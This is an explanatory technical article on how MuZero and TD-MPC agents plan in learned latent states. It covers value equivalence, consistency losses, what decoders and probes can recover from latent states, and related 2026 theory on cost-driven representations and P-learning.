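# Decoding observations from the latent states of MuZero and TD-MPC agents

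## How MuZero and TD-MPC plan without predicting observations

MuZero and TD-MPC are families of reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error. Both plan their actions with a learned model of their environment. DeepMind introduced MuZero in 2019 for board games and Atari video games, and researchers at the University of California San Diego introduced TD-MPC in 2022 for controlling simulated robots. Both agents summarise their situation in a latent state, which is a vector or a stack of feature maps, and predict the future as a sequence of these states. Their training doesn't require them to turn a latent state back into a game screen, a board position or a set of joint angles, so the numbers in it have no predefined meaning.

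A decoder is a network trained to reconstruct an observation from a latent state, and a probe is a smaller model trained to predict one specific variable from it, such as the angle of a pole. Researchers use both to learn what information an agent has when it plans, and whether the future it predicts resembles what would actually happen.

### Basic terms

At each time step the environment is in some state, the full set of facts that determine what can happen next. The agent receives an observation $o_t$, which may reveal the state only in part: a single video frame shows where a ball is but not how fast it moves. The agent then takes an action $a_{t+1}$. The environment moves to a new state and returns a new observation $o_{t+1}$ and a reward $r_{t+1}$, a number that scores the step. A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each action. The value of a situation is the total reward that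 the agent can expect from it under its policy, with later rewards counting for less:

$$v_t=\mathbb{E}\left[r_{t+1}+\gamma r_{t+2}+\gamma^2 r_{t+3}+\dots\right]$$

The discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. $Q$ is the value of taking a given action now and following the policy afterwards.

Model-free agents learn a policy or a value function directly from experience. Model-based agents also learn how the environment responds to actions, so they can predict the effects of an action before taking it. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) describes a common design with four parts: an encoder that compresses observations, a memory, a dynamics model that predicts the next latent state, and a decoder that reconstructs observations. Dreamer, a widely used agent of this type, learns partly by reconstructing its observations. Oh treats the decoder as optional. Reconstruction keeps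 latent states tied to sensory experience, but some agents need their latent states only for planning.

MuZero and TD-MPC plan without predicting observations. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019), which introduced MuZero, argues that reconstructing observations uses most of a model's capacity on detail that may be irrelevant.

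### MuZero's networks and search

MuZero descends from AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program for chess, shogi and Go. AlphaZero looked ahead with a perfect simulator: it used the rules of the game to work out which moves were legal, what position followed each move and when the game was over. MuZero has no such rules and uses three networks instead. With $z$ for a latent state and a hat for a prediction, they compute

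$$z^0=h(o_1,\dots,o_t),\qquad (\hat r^k,z^k)=g(z^{k-1},a^k),\qquad (\hat p^k,\hat v^k)=f(z^k)$$

The encoder $h$, which MuZero's papers call the representation network or function, turns recent observations into a latent state. The dynamics network $g$ predicts the reward and the next latent state from a latent state and a candidate action. The prediction network $f$ computes a policy and a value from any latent state. The superscript $k$ counts imagined steps. Since $g$ is deterministic, the same latent state and action always lead to the same next latent state.

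For Atari, MuZero's encoder receives the last 32 colour frames at 96 × 96 pixels and the last 32 actions, about 1.2 million numbers in total, and reduces them to 256 feature maps of 6 × 6, or 9,216 numbers. For Go, it receives the last eight board positions and returns 256 maps of 19 × 19, or 92,416 numbers, far more than the positions themselves take up. The encoder's output therefore has enough room for all the information about a Go board, and whether the agent keeps that information depends on training.

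To choose a move, MuZero runs Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible futures from $z^0$ one node at a time. Each simulation moves down the tree, picking the highest-scoring action at every node. An action's score is its average return so far plus a bonus, which is large for actions to which the policy network assigns high probability and which the search has rarely tried. At the edge of the tree, the search calls $g$ once to create a new latent state and $f$ once to evaluate it, then updates the averages along the path. Schrittwieser and colleagues ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. Each action's share of the visits at the root forms an improved policy, from which the agent samples its move.

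MuZero checks the legality of moves only at the root of its search tree. Deeper in the tree, the search can consider illegal moves, although the policy network soon learns to avoid them. The search can also continue past the end of a game. Some latent states in the tree may therefore not correspond to any possible position, and for those states there is no true observation to compare with a decoder's output.

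The learned model was good enough for MuZero to match AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceed it in Go. In Go, the model also worked well in searches a hundred times longer than those in training. In Atari, extra search stopped helping at about 100 simulations, and Schrittwieser and colleagues presume that the model was less accurate there.

### MuZero's loss

A training step takes a stretch of recorded play, encodes the observations up to its start, and applies $g$ repeatedly with the actions that the agent really took. The number of imagined steps, $K$, was five in all of Schrittwieser and colleagues' experiments. The loss compares the predictions at each step with targets from the record:

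$$\ell_t(\theta)=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\left[\ell^{r}(r_{t+k},\hat r_t^{k})+\ell^{v}(G_{t+k},\hat v_t^{k})+\ell^{p}(\pi_{t+k},\hat p_t^{k})\right]+c\,\|\theta\|^2$$

Here $r_{t+k}$ is the observed reward and $\pi_{t+k}$ is the policy that tree search produced at that step. The value target $G_{t+k}$ is the final result in a board game. In Atari it is the discounted reward over the next ten steps plus an estimate of the value after them. The last term penalizes large network weights $\theta$. Board games give no reward before the end, so their loss omits the reward term.

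The record contains $o_{t+1}$ to $o_{t+5}$, but no term in MuZero's loss compares them, or their encodings, with the imagined states. These observations affect training only indirectly, because the searches that produced the target policies started from them. At each Atari step, the targets for a latent state of 9,216 numbers are at most 18 action probabilities, one value and one reward. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026), a theoretical study of MuZero's approach in a classical control problem, calls this implicit learning of the dynamics, since $g$ is trained only through the quantities that the agent predicts from $g$'s outputs.

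Schrittwieser and colleagues deliberately did not require MuZero's latent states to contain enough information to reconstruct the observation, or to match the true state of the environment. They aimed for value equivalence, which roughly means that planning in the model gives the same values as planning in the real environment.

### TD-MPC and TD-MPC2

MuZero's tree search needs a short list of possible actions, which does not exist for a robot whose joints accept any torque within a range. TD-MPC, introduced in *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (Hansen, Wang and Su, 2022), plans differently by combining two established techniques. Model predictive control optimises a short sequence of actions, carries out the first one and then plans again. Temporal-difference learning trains a value estimate towards the observed reward plus the discounted estimate for the next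 step. The agent has an encoder $h$, a dynamics network $d$, a reward network $R$, a value network $Q$ and a policy network that proposes actions.

At each step the planner encodes the current observation once, samples some 500 action sequences of length $H$, and unrolls each of them in latent space. It scores a sequence by

$$\sum_{k=1}^{H}\gamma^{k-1}R(z^{k-1},a^{k})+\gamma^{H}Q(z^{H},a^{H+1})$$

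so that the value network stands in for everything beyond the horizon. The planner keeps the 64 best sequences, shifts its sampling distribution towards them and repeats, usually six times. The horizon was five steps in TD-MPC. It is three in TD-MPC2, the successor that Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) presented in *TD-MPC2*.

TD-MPC placed no constraint on the numbers in its latent state, and on some tasks its gradients exploded and learning broke down. TD-MPC2 normalises these numbers. Its default latent state has 512 numbers in 64 groups of eight, and a softmax makes the numbers in each group positive and sum to one. This favours sparse states, in which a few entries make up most of the total. As in Go, the latent state can be much larger than the observation. In Cartpole Swingup, where a moving cart must swing a pole upright, the agent observes only five numbers.

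Training unrolls the model along recorded actions, as in MuZero. For the imagined step from $z^{k-1}$ to $z^k=d(z^{k-1},a_{t+k})$, the loss of the original TD-MPC is

$$L^k=c_1\left(R(z^{k-1},a_{t+k})-r_{t+k}\right)^2+c_2\left(Q(z^{k-1},a_{t+k})-y_{t+k}\right)^2+c_3\left\|z^k-\bar h(o_{t+k})\right\|^2$$

where $y_{t+k}$ is the temporal-difference target and $\bar h$ is a slowly updated copy of the encoder. The total loss adds up these steps, and each step counts half as much as the one before.

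The term with $c_3$ is the consistency loss, which pulls the imagined state towards the encoding of the observation that actually followed. Later observations enter this loss only in encoded form. Gradients do not flow through the target, but they flow back along the imagined steps to $z^0$, so the term trains the encoder as well as the dynamics network.

TD-MPC2 keeps this structure. It treats reward and value prediction as classification over 101 bins and takes the consistency target from the current encoder, with gradients blocked. The loss weights are 20 for consistency and 0.1 each for reward and value. The terms have different scales, so the 200-to-1 ratio does not measure their relative influence on the latent state.

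### What the consistency loss changes

Plain MuZero learns only from reward, value and policy. TD-MPC also has a consistency loss, which trains it to predict its encoder's next output and so helps shape its latent states. Hansen and colleagues blur this difference in their 2022 introduction when they describe learning the representation "purely from rewards", even though consistency has the largest coefficient in their loss. Recovering much of the observation from TD-MPC2's latent states is therefore weak evidence about what reward and value prediction achieve alone.

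The consistency loss does not require the latent state to encode the whole observation. If the encoder ignores the colour of the floor, the target lacks the colour too, so the dynamics network incurs no error by leaving it out. An encoder that mapped every observation to the same vector would even reduce the loss to zero, although that vector would be useless for predicting reward and value. The loss favours predictable latent states, because the dynamics network has to predict whatever information the encoder keeps.

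Hansen and colleagues compared four versions of the original TD-MPC on 15 control tasks. The version with no extra loss term did worst on average. Adding a reconstruction loss or a contrastive loss, which also matches predicted encodings to actual ones, improved performance, and adding the consistency loss gave the steadiest results. The observations were short vectors of positions and velocities, so the comparison does not test the main objection to reconstruction, which is that it makes the model learn unnecessary visual detail such as shading.

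In another experiment, agents learned to walk and were then retrained to run. Retraining was only slightly slower with the encoder frozen, but considerably slower with the dynamics network frozen too. The encoder had evidently kept information useful for running, while the dynamics network was more specific to walking.

EfficientZero, a successor to MuZero, soon added a similar term. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) introduced the agent in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, arguing that rewards, values and policies give too little signal to learn a good model from limited play. EfficientZero unrolls the dynamics network for five steps and trains each predicted latent state to match the encoding of the frame observed at that step. It projects both through a further small network before comparing them, so they can still differ in ways the projection discards.

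EfficientZero's mean score on a set of Atari games was 194.3% of human performance after two hours of play in each. On an image-based version of Cartpole Swingup, Hansen and colleagues report scores of 219 for MuZero, 813 for EfficientZero and 770 for TD-MPC after 100,000 steps. Besides adding the consistency loss, EfficientZero changed two other parts of MuZero and had extra training before the Cartpole test, so its higher score there cannot be attributed to the consistency loss alone.

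A consistency loss can also hurt learning. *UniZero* (2024), which presents a transformer-based successor to MuZero, reports that MuZero with this loss learned Pong quickly when the encoder received four frames at a time. With only one frame, which does not show the ball's direction, it failed to converge within 500,000 steps. The paper attributes this to the loss tying each imagined state too closely to a single observation and weakening the history it carries.

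### One observation and two imagined steps

Suppose a TD-MPC2 agent controls the cart and pole. At time $t$ it observes the cart's position, the pole's angle and the speeds of both, and the encoder turns this observation into $z^0=h(o_t)$. This is an encoded state, meaning the agent computed it directly from a real observation.

The planner now evaluates a push to the left followed by a push to the right. It computes $z^1=d(z^0,\text{left})$ and then $z^2=d(z^1,\text{right})$. Both are unrolled states, computed without any measurement made after time $t$. Any error in $z^1$ passes into $z^2$.

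If the agent actually pushes left and then right, it receives the observation $o_{t+2}$, which the encoder maps to the encoded state $h(o_{t+2})$. This vector and $z^2$ represent the same moment, but the model predicted $z^2$ without seeing $o_{t+2}$. In TD-MPC2, the consistency loss trains the two to be close, at least for actions like those in the training data. In a plain MuZero agent, they need only lead to the same predictions of reward, value and policy. *UniZero*, citing earlier visualisations of MuZero's latent states, warns that the two can diverge and make planning unstable.

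A decoder fitted only to encoded states may draw the pole accurately from $h(o_{t+2})$ but wrongly from $z^2$, the dynamics network's prediction for the same time step. The dynamics network may have lost the pole's angle, or it may have stored the angle in a form that was not in the decoder's training data.

Both agents compute a new encoded state after every real step, and in normal use unrolled states exist only inside the planner. These states are at most three steps ahead of the last observation in TD-MPC2, while the branches of MuZero's search tree have no fixed depth limit.

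### Successors and use in 2026

Both families are still in active use. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranks TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control, and lists robustness and transfer between tasks as open problems. Much of TD-MPC2's reputation comes from the range of tasks it can handle. Hansen and colleagues ran it on 104 tasks with one set of hyperparameters. They also trained individual agents of different sizes, each on 80 tasks at once, and the average score rose from 16.0 with 1 million parameters to 70.6 with 317 million.

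Recent work mostly changes the planner. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026) runs the full TD-MPC2 planner only at some steps and uses a small, fast network at the rest, and it tests this variant on 103 tasks. *Dream-MPC* (2026), which also runs TD-MPC2 in its experiments, plans by following gradients through the latent model. The research platform *stable-worldmodel* (2026) includes TD-MPC2 with its consistency loss intact.

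*Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) replaces MuZero's single latent state with a set of slots, each meant to represent a separate object, and searches over those slots.

The two families still suit different tasks. TD-MPC2's planner samples from a continuous distribution, so it can't be applied directly to discrete choices such as the buttons of an Atari controller. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) discusses this problem at length. It also describes TD-MPC2 as designed for state-based inputs, meaning vectors of positions and velocities. Most of TD-MPC2's published tests do use such inputs, but Hansen and colleagues also ran it from images on ten tasks, where it performed about as well as DreamerV3, a later version of Dreamer.

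## What value equivalence allows a latent state to discard

Value equivalence, which Schrittwieser and colleagues aimed for, has an exact definition. The definition shows which details a model can leave out without harming its plans, and therefore which details a decoder may fail to find.

A small example maze has two corridors, one with red walls and one with blue, and each has a goal at its right-hand end. The agent sees its position and the colour of the walls, and it can move left or right. The move after it reaches a goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Colour doesn't affect where a move leads or what reward it earns. With a discount of 0.9, a cell $d$ moves from the goal is worth $0.9^d$ to an agent that heads straight there, so a cell three moves away is worth $0.9^3=0.729$ in both corridors.

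### The exact definition

A model in this theory is a pair: a reward function $r$ and a transition rule $P$, which gives the probability of each next state. Let $v$ be any function that assigns a number to every state. The Bellman update of $v$ under a policy $\pi$ looks one step ahead:

$$(\mathcal T_\pi v)(s)=\mathbb E\left[r(s,A)+\gamma\,v(S')\right]$$

The action $A$ comes from the policy $\pi$, and the next state $S'$ comes from the transition rule. Repeating the update makes any starting function converge to the value function of $\pi$, which is why many planning methods rely on it.

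The definition comes from Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. A learned model, marked with a tilde, is value equivalent to the environment for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal V$ if

$$\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi v=\mathcal T_\pi v\quad\text{for every }\pi\in\Pi\text{ and every }v\in\mathcal V.$$

Suppose a model of the maze gets every move and reward right, but turns the walls red after one step whatever their colour was. If $\mathcal V$ contains only functions of the distance to the goal, this model is value equivalent to the maze. It is no longer value equivalent if $\mathcal V$ also contains a function that equals 1 in red cells and 0 in blue ones. For a blue cell far from the goal, the true update of that function is 0, while the model gives $0.9\times1=0.9$.

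Adding policies or functions can therefore only shrink the set of permitted models. The true model always stays in the set, and if $\Pi$ and $\mathcal V$ contain every policy and every function, no other model does. A new function shrinks the set only if it is not a weighted sum of functions already in $\mathcal V$. For known rewards and finite numbers of states $|S|$ and actions $|A|$, Grimm and colleagues proved that the permitted transition rules have at most

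$$|S|\left(|S||A|-mk\right)$$

free dimensions, where $m$ counts the independent policies and $k$ the independent functions. An environment with 20 states and two actions has transition rules with 760 free numbers. Two policies, "always left" and "always right", and five functions reduce this to at most 600. With 20 functions, only the true rule remains.

The practical reason to choose a small $\mathcal V$ is that a model with limited capacity can use that capacity for what matters to planning. Grimm and colleagues tested this on two grid games and a cart-and-pole task, comparing value-equivalent models with models fitted to predict transitions as accurately as possible. The value-equivalent models generally produced better policies, especially when the models were small.

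### Proper value equivalence

The red-wall function has nothing to do with reaching the goal, so a planner has no use for it. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, removed the need to choose functions at all. They required agreement after $k$ Bellman updates instead of one, and let $k$ grow without limit. The starting function then stops mattering, and the condition becomes

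$$\tilde v_\pi=v_\pi\quad\text{for every }\pi\in\Pi.$$

A proper value-equivalent model gives each policy in a set $\Pi$ the same value as the environment does. Many different models can satisfy this condition, even when $\Pi$ contains every policy. If the condition holds for all deterministic policies, planning with the model can still find an optimal policy, because any policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the environment.

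The model that predicts every wall as red passes this weaker test. Grimm and colleagues proved more generally that if part of the state never affects the value of any policy in the set, a model can reset that part to a fixed setting at every step and remain proper value equivalent.

The model's movements can also be wrong. In a test on a grid of four rooms, one such model made diagonal moves that the environment forbids, although every policy had the correct value. In a more extreme construction from the same paper, every state leads only to itself. For an agent that always moves right, the cell with value 0.729 could lead back to itself forever and give a reward of 0.0729 at each step, since $0.0729/(1-0.9)=0.729$. Decoded states from this model would show an agent that never moves, even though the value is correct.

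### How MuZero's loss relates to the definitions

MuZero's loss rules out that frozen model because the loss compares predicted rewards and values with their targets at each imagined step. When the agent walks to the goal from three moves away, the recorded rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the value rises from 0.729 to 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The frozen model gets the total value right, but it would predict a reward of 0.0729 and a value of 0.729 at every step.

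Grimm and colleagues derived a formal link between the two. They simplified MuZero's loss to squared errors in reward and value, left out the policy term, and assumed that errors in the value function are not concentrated in a few rarely visited states. For the agent's current policy $\pi$ and some constant $C$, they showed that

$$C\,\mathbb E[\ell_t]\ \ge\ \left\|v_\pi-\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi^{K}v_\pi\right\|^2.$$

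The right-hand side measures how far the model is from proper value equivalence for that policy. Reducing MuZero's loss towards zero therefore reduces this error towards zero, but the frozen model shows that reducing the error does not necessarily reduce the loss.

The inequality applies to one policy, but optimal planning is guaranteed only if the model is trained on all deterministic policies. Grimm and colleagues tried to narrow this gap by storing MuZero's past policies and training the model to predict the values of those policies as well. With this change, the median score across 57 Atari games rose slightly but significantly.

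*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) places TD-MPC's value loss in the same family and found that such losses can favour wrong models when the model is stochastic, because they reward low variance. MuZero and TD-MPC2 avoid this bias because their dynamics networks are deterministic.

Voelcker and colleagues also proved that, under continuity conditions, a deterministic latent model can predict the correct expected value one step ahead even in a random environment. Suppose a move leads with equal probability to a cell worth 0.9 or one worth 0.5. The single predicted latent state only needs to have a value of 0.7, so it could be the latent state of a third cell, and decoding it could show a position the agent cannot reach in one move. A consistency loss based on squared error instead pulls the prediction towards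 the average of the two cells' encodings. That average is guaranteed to have the correct value only if value is a linear function of the latent state plus a constant.

### Which observations may share a latent state

The theory so far takes the environment's states as given and defines which models of them are acceptable. MuZero learns the states as well as the model. Grimm and colleagues left open whether value equivalence would lead to a suitable state representation, so their theorems do not directly describe what an encoder keeps.

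MuZero's dynamics and prediction networks receive only the latent state and the chosen actions, so if the encoder maps two observations to the same latent state, the predictions for both will be the same after the same sequence of actions. MuZero can merge the two observations without raising its loss only if their average targets for reward, value and policy match after every sequence of actions in the training data.

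The red and blue cells three moves from the goal pass this test. They have the same value and the same best action, and taking the same action from each leads to cells that match in the same way. The latent states of this pair, and of every other matching pair along the corridors, may merge.

Suppose there is also a mirrored corridor with its goal at the left-hand end, and an arrow on each wall that points to the goal. A cell three moves from this goal is also worth 0.729, but moving right from it leads to a cell worth $0.9^4=0.656$, whereas in the original corridor the same move leads to a cell worth 0.81. If the two cells shared a latent state and were equally common, the best single prediction of the next value under squared error would be 0.733, which is wrong by 0.077 each time. The policy prediction would be even less accurate, because search favors right in one cell and left in the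 other, and the best prediction from a shared state would give both moves equal probability. Low loss therefore requires separate latent states, even though the two cells have equal values.

Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, sorted such merging rules by how much they let an encoder combine. Under $Q^*$-irrelevance, two situations may merge only if every action has the same optimal value in both. Bisimulation is stricter and requires that, for every action, the two give the same expected reward and the same probabilities over next latent states. For example, suppose two situations each allow only one action. The first gives a reward of 0.9 immediately, and the second gives nothing now and 1 on the next move. With a discount factor of 0.9, both are worth 0.9, so $Q^*$-irrelevance lets them merge, but bisimulation doesn't because their immediate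 rewards differ.

Ni and colleagues classify the representation learned by a fully trained TD-MPC or EfficientZero as a bisimulation, since both agents learn to predict the next latent state. MuZero's representation satisfies $Q^*$-irrelevance and also predicts rewards, but they list its exact type as unknown. A bisimulation can still map the red and blue corridors to the same latent state, so a consistency loss alone does not ensure that the latent state retains wall colour.

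Value equivalence compares two models of the same states, whereas bisimulation compares two states. Both require less than an exact copy of the environment. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) requires a faithful latent model to give different environment states different latent states, which would forbid merging the corridors.

### Permitted loss and actual loss

These rules allow an encoder to discard some information but don't require it to, and there are good reasons to expect that much of that information survives in a trained agent. An encoder that copied the whole observation into the latent state could reach the same prediction loss as one that dropped the colour. Similarly, Ni and colleagues proved that an encoder that keeps enough to predict observations also satisfies bisimulation and $Q^*$-irrelevance, although the reverse need not hold.

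No term in MuZero's loss measures how much information a latent state contains. The penalty on large weights may weaken connections that serve no purpose, but it doesn't target colour specifically. The latent state also usually has room for irrelevant details. Colour in the maze needs only one number, and MuZero's latent states have thousands. An encoder with random initial weights already passes on a good part of its input, and training may leave an irrelevant detail in place because removing it would not reduce the loss. Capacity is somewhat limited in Atari, where the latent state is much smaller than the input, so fine visual detail could easily be lost.

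A consistency loss favours predictable latent states, so it discourages encoding surplus information that is unpredictable, such as random flicker on the walls. Wall colour that stays constant along a corridor is easy to predict and adds little to the loss, so it can remain in the latent state.

Writers on world models sometimes don't distinguish between what a latent state can discard and what it does discard. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, groups MuZero, EfficientZero and TD-MPC2 together and gives their training objective as "Bellman-relevant statistics only". This phrase describes what the agents have to predict, but a reader could easily think it describes what their latent states contain. It also fits EfficientZero and TD-MPC2 poorly, because both have a consistency loss. Elsewhere, Kim writes more carefully that a compact state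 sufficient for control "can discard" the details needed for a realistic picture.

The opposite assumption, that latent states keep details decisions don't need, is just as hard to support without looking inside the agent. Yue, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Value-Consistent Representation Learning for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, argue that training an agent to match predicted and actual latent states makes it store such visual details. They added a loss that compares the action values of imagined and real states. They measured value errors and game scores, which do not show which visual details the latent states held.

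### What a decoder should find

The theory's firmest predictions are about variables that change a reward, a value or the best action. An agent with low loss must keep these in some form, at least for situations like those in its training data. Discarding a variable that shifts the value by 0.001 barely raises the loss, while discarding one that reverses the best move raises it a great deal. In Cartpole Swingup, the latent state should keep the angle of the pole but may discard the shading of the floor.

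Encoded and unrolled states can differ in what they discard. Suppose MuZero's encoder records that the corridor's walls are blue, but its dynamics network always outputs states that encode red walls. A decoder would then show blue walls for the current observation and red walls after one imagined step, but every plan would still be correct. A consistency loss would penalise this change, because the encoder would still record blue walls for the next real observation.

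| Detail in the maze | Encoded state | Unrolled state in plain MuZero | Unrolled state with a consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance and direction to the goal | Must survive | Must survive | Must survive |
| Wall colour | May vanish | May vanish or change | Should survive if the encoder keeps it |
| Random flicker on the walls | May vanish | May vanish | Unpredictable, so the loss favours an encoder that drops it |

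These predictions apply to agents trained on one narrow task. Under some conditions, often involving a wider range of goals or policies, an agent does have to represent the full state to predict values.

When two observations really have merged, the decoder's output follows from its own loss. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the observations behind a latent state $z$ are red and the rest are blue. A decoder $D$ trained with squared error minimises

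$$q\,\|D(z)-\text{red}\|^2+(1-q)\,\|D(z)-\text{blue}\|^2,$$

and the minimum lies at $D(z)=q\,\text{red}+(1-q)\,\text{blue}$, the average of the two. Write red as (255, 0, 0) and blue as (0, 0, 255), in the usual scale for screen colours. If the corridors are equally common, the decoder paints the walls (127.5, 0, 127.5), a purple that exists nowhere in the maze. The same averaging turns an object that could be in several places into a faint smear over all of them. Blur in a decoded image can therefore mean that the agent treats several situations as one, although a weak decoder can also produce it.

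The average can also look like an accurate reconstruction. If 80% of the observations come from the red corridor, the decoder renders every wall as (204, 0, 51), a slightly purplish red. Someone who compared its output only with frames from the red corridor might conclude that the agent had stored the colour, even though the latent state contains nothing about it. Comparing the output with frames from the blue corridor would reveal the mistake, because the decoder would render those walls in the same red.

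## When predicting values forces an agent to represent the full state

In the maze with red and blue corridors, an agent can predict every value without knowing the colour of the walls, because colour never affects a reward. Few variables in a control task are this irrelevant. A cart's speed may not affect the reward directly, but it determines where the cart will be a moment later, and position does affect the reward. An agent that predicts rewards far enough ahead therefore has to keep track of speed.

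Two 2026 papers formalize this argument, one for linear systems with a single cost and the other for agents that learn values for many goals.

### Recovering the state of a linear system from its costs

Suppose a cart has position $p$ and velocity $v$, which change at each step by

$$p_{t+1}=0.9\,p_t+0.1\,v_t,\qquad v_{t+1}=0.9\,v_t.$$

The cart's reward at each step is $-p^2$, where $p$ is its position, so the reward doesn't depend directly on velocity. A cart at $p=1$ receives −1 now whether its velocity is 2 or −2. One step later it will be at 1.1 or 0.7, respectively, so its total reward over the two steps is −2.21 or −1.49. An agent must distinguish these two situations to predict the two-step total correctly.

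In matrix form, with $x=(p,v)$, the two-step cost is $x^\top Gx$, where

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0&0.9\end{pmatrix},\quad W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad G=W+A^\top WA=\begin{pmatrix}1.81&0.09\\0.09&0.01\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues of $G$ are about 1.814 and 0.0055. Each is the cost of moving one unit from the origin along its eigenvector. The eigenvector for the smaller eigenvalue points almost entirely along velocity. Because that eigenvalue is small but above zero, velocity affects the cost only slightly.

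Tian, Zhang, Tedrake and Sra, in *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, use the general form of this condition, called cost observability. For a state with $d$ variables, they add up the costs of $d$ steps,

$$G=\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}(A^k)^\top WA^k,$$

and require every eigenvalue of $G$ to exceed some fixed positive number. Every variable, and every combination of variables, must then affect the cost within $d$ steps. If the cart also had a temperature that affected neither its motion nor its cost, $G$ would gain a row and a column of zeros and a third eigenvalue of exactly zero. No amount of cost data could reveal the temperature.

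Their method learns an encoder from costs alone. The agent receives only noisy linear measurements of the state. It takes random actions and stacks its last few observations and actions into a long vector $y_t$. It then fits a quadratic function of this vector to $\bar c_t$, the total cost of the next $d$ steps minus the cost of the actions themselves:

$$\min_{N,\,b}\ \sum_t\left(y_t^\top N y_t+b-\bar c_t\right)^2$$

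The constant $b$ absorbs the average effect of noise. This regression corresponds to value prediction in MuZero. Factoring the fitted matrix as $N=E^\top E$ gives a linear encoder, $z_t=Ey_t$, and the latent state has as many dimensions as $N$ has eigenvalues clearly above zero. With the temperature included, the latent state would still have two dimensions, and this encoder could not keep the temperature by accident, as a neural encoder might.

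With enough data, the latent state approaches

$$z_t\approx S\,G^{1/2}\,\hat x_t.$$

Here $\hat x_t$ is the best estimate of the true state given the history, and $S$ is an orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation or reflection. The costs cannot determine $S$, because the predicted cost is the squared length of $z_t$ plus a constant, and rotating or reflecting a vector doesn't change its length. So a single entry of the latent state need not correspond to position or velocity. A linear probe can still recover both, since it only has to undo one fixed matrix.

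The factor $G^{1/2}$ determines how easily a probe can recover the state from the latent state. It multiplies the strong direction by 1.35 and the velocity-like direction by 0.074, an 18-fold difference. An error of 0.01 in the latent state therefore puts the probe's estimate off by about 0.007 in the strong direction and 0.13 in the velocity-like one. When the sum covers the cart's whole future instead of two steps, the eigenvalues of $G$ become 6.77 and 1.13, and the scales differ by a factor of only 2.4. Long-run values thus carry much more information about velocity than short-run costs do.

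Tian and colleagues proved that a controller built on such a latent state is close to optimal, with an excess cost that shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ as the number of steps of data, $T$, grows. Learning from one cost per step instead of whole observations makes the bound grow much faster with the size of the system.

### Misaligned coordinates

The agent also needs a dynamics model, and Tian and colleagues analysed two ways to learn one. The explicit method fits a linear map from the current latent state and action to the encoding of what followed, much as a consistency loss does. The MuZero-style method uses the current history and action in a second regression to predict the total cost starting at the next step. It then factors the result to obtain a predicted next latent state, without comparing latent states at this stage.

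Each factorisation leaves its own rotation undetermined, and nothing forces the two rotations to match. Suppose the encoder would map the next observation to $(3,4)$, while the dynamics model predicts $(4,-3)$. Both vectors have a squared length of 25, so the predicted cost is correct, but a decoder fitted to the encoder's outputs would recover the wrong position and velocity from the prediction. A second imagined step would start from the wrong latent state.

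To repair this, they fit a matrix that maps the predicted latent states to the encodings of the observations that actually followed. This amounts to a consistency loss applied after the encoder is trained, and it gives the MuZero-style method the same kind of guarantee as the explicit one.

MuZero has no such repair step, but it predicts several steps ahead, so its dynamics network takes its own output as input. If that output were $(4,-3)$ when the next step required $(3,4)$, the prediction for that step would usually be wrong, and training would correct the output. Tian and colleagues recommend multi-step prediction for this reason, although their proof covers only one step.

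The argument is weaker for neural networks. A linear model applies the same matrix to every latent state, but a neural network can predict the right value from encoded and unrolled states even if the two store the cart's position in different forms.

### P-learning: many goals instead of one

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, asked when a model-free agent's action values determine how the environment works. They consider agents that learn a separate value function for each goal $g$ in a set, where each goal has its own reward function. Let

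$$M(s',g)=r(s',g)+\gamma V(s',g)$$

be the worth of arriving in state $s'$ when pursuing $g$. Written with one row per goal and one column per state, $M$ turns the Bellman equation into a linear system for each state and action:

$$M\,P(s,a)=Q(s,a)$$

The agent's values, its policies and the reward functions supply everything except $P(s,a)$, the list of probabilities of the next states. P-learning starts from a guess $P_0$ and reduces the mismatch between the two sides by gradient descent. In a finite environment it converges to

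$$P_\infty=M^+Q+(I-M^+M)P_0,$$

where $M^+$ is the pseudo-inverse of $M$. The second term is the part of the initial guess that lies in the null space of $M$. This space contains every change to the transition rule that leaves all the action values the same, which is the freedom that value equivalence allows.

Suppose a move in the maze leads to either a red or a blue cell, and arriving in either is worth 0.9. With this one goal, $M=(0.9\ \ 0.9)$. If P-learning starts from a guess of 20% red and 80% blue, it stays there, because that guess already gives the correct value of 0.9. Now suppose a second goal gives a reward of 1 for reaching a red cell and then ends the episode. If the agent can't reach the red corridor from a blue cell, the new row is $(1\ \ 0)$. The value of the move under the new goal is then the probability of landing on red, and $M$ no longer has a null space.

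The number of goals required depends on how random the environment is. In a deterministic finite environment, each action leads to a single state, so it is enough to find the column of $M$ that matches $Q(s,a)$, provided all the columns differ. Letcher and colleagues proved that one goal is enough to make them differ for almost every reward function, meaning that a reward drawn at random from a continuous distribution fails with probability zero.

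The exceptions include many ordinary tasks. For example, in a maze with reward only at the goal, all cells at the same distance from the goal have the same value, so their columns can be identical.

In a stochastic environment, $M$ must have full rank, which requires at least as many goals as states. One goal per state is the standard example. But if each action can lead to only $N$ known candidate states, $N-1$ generic goals are enough.

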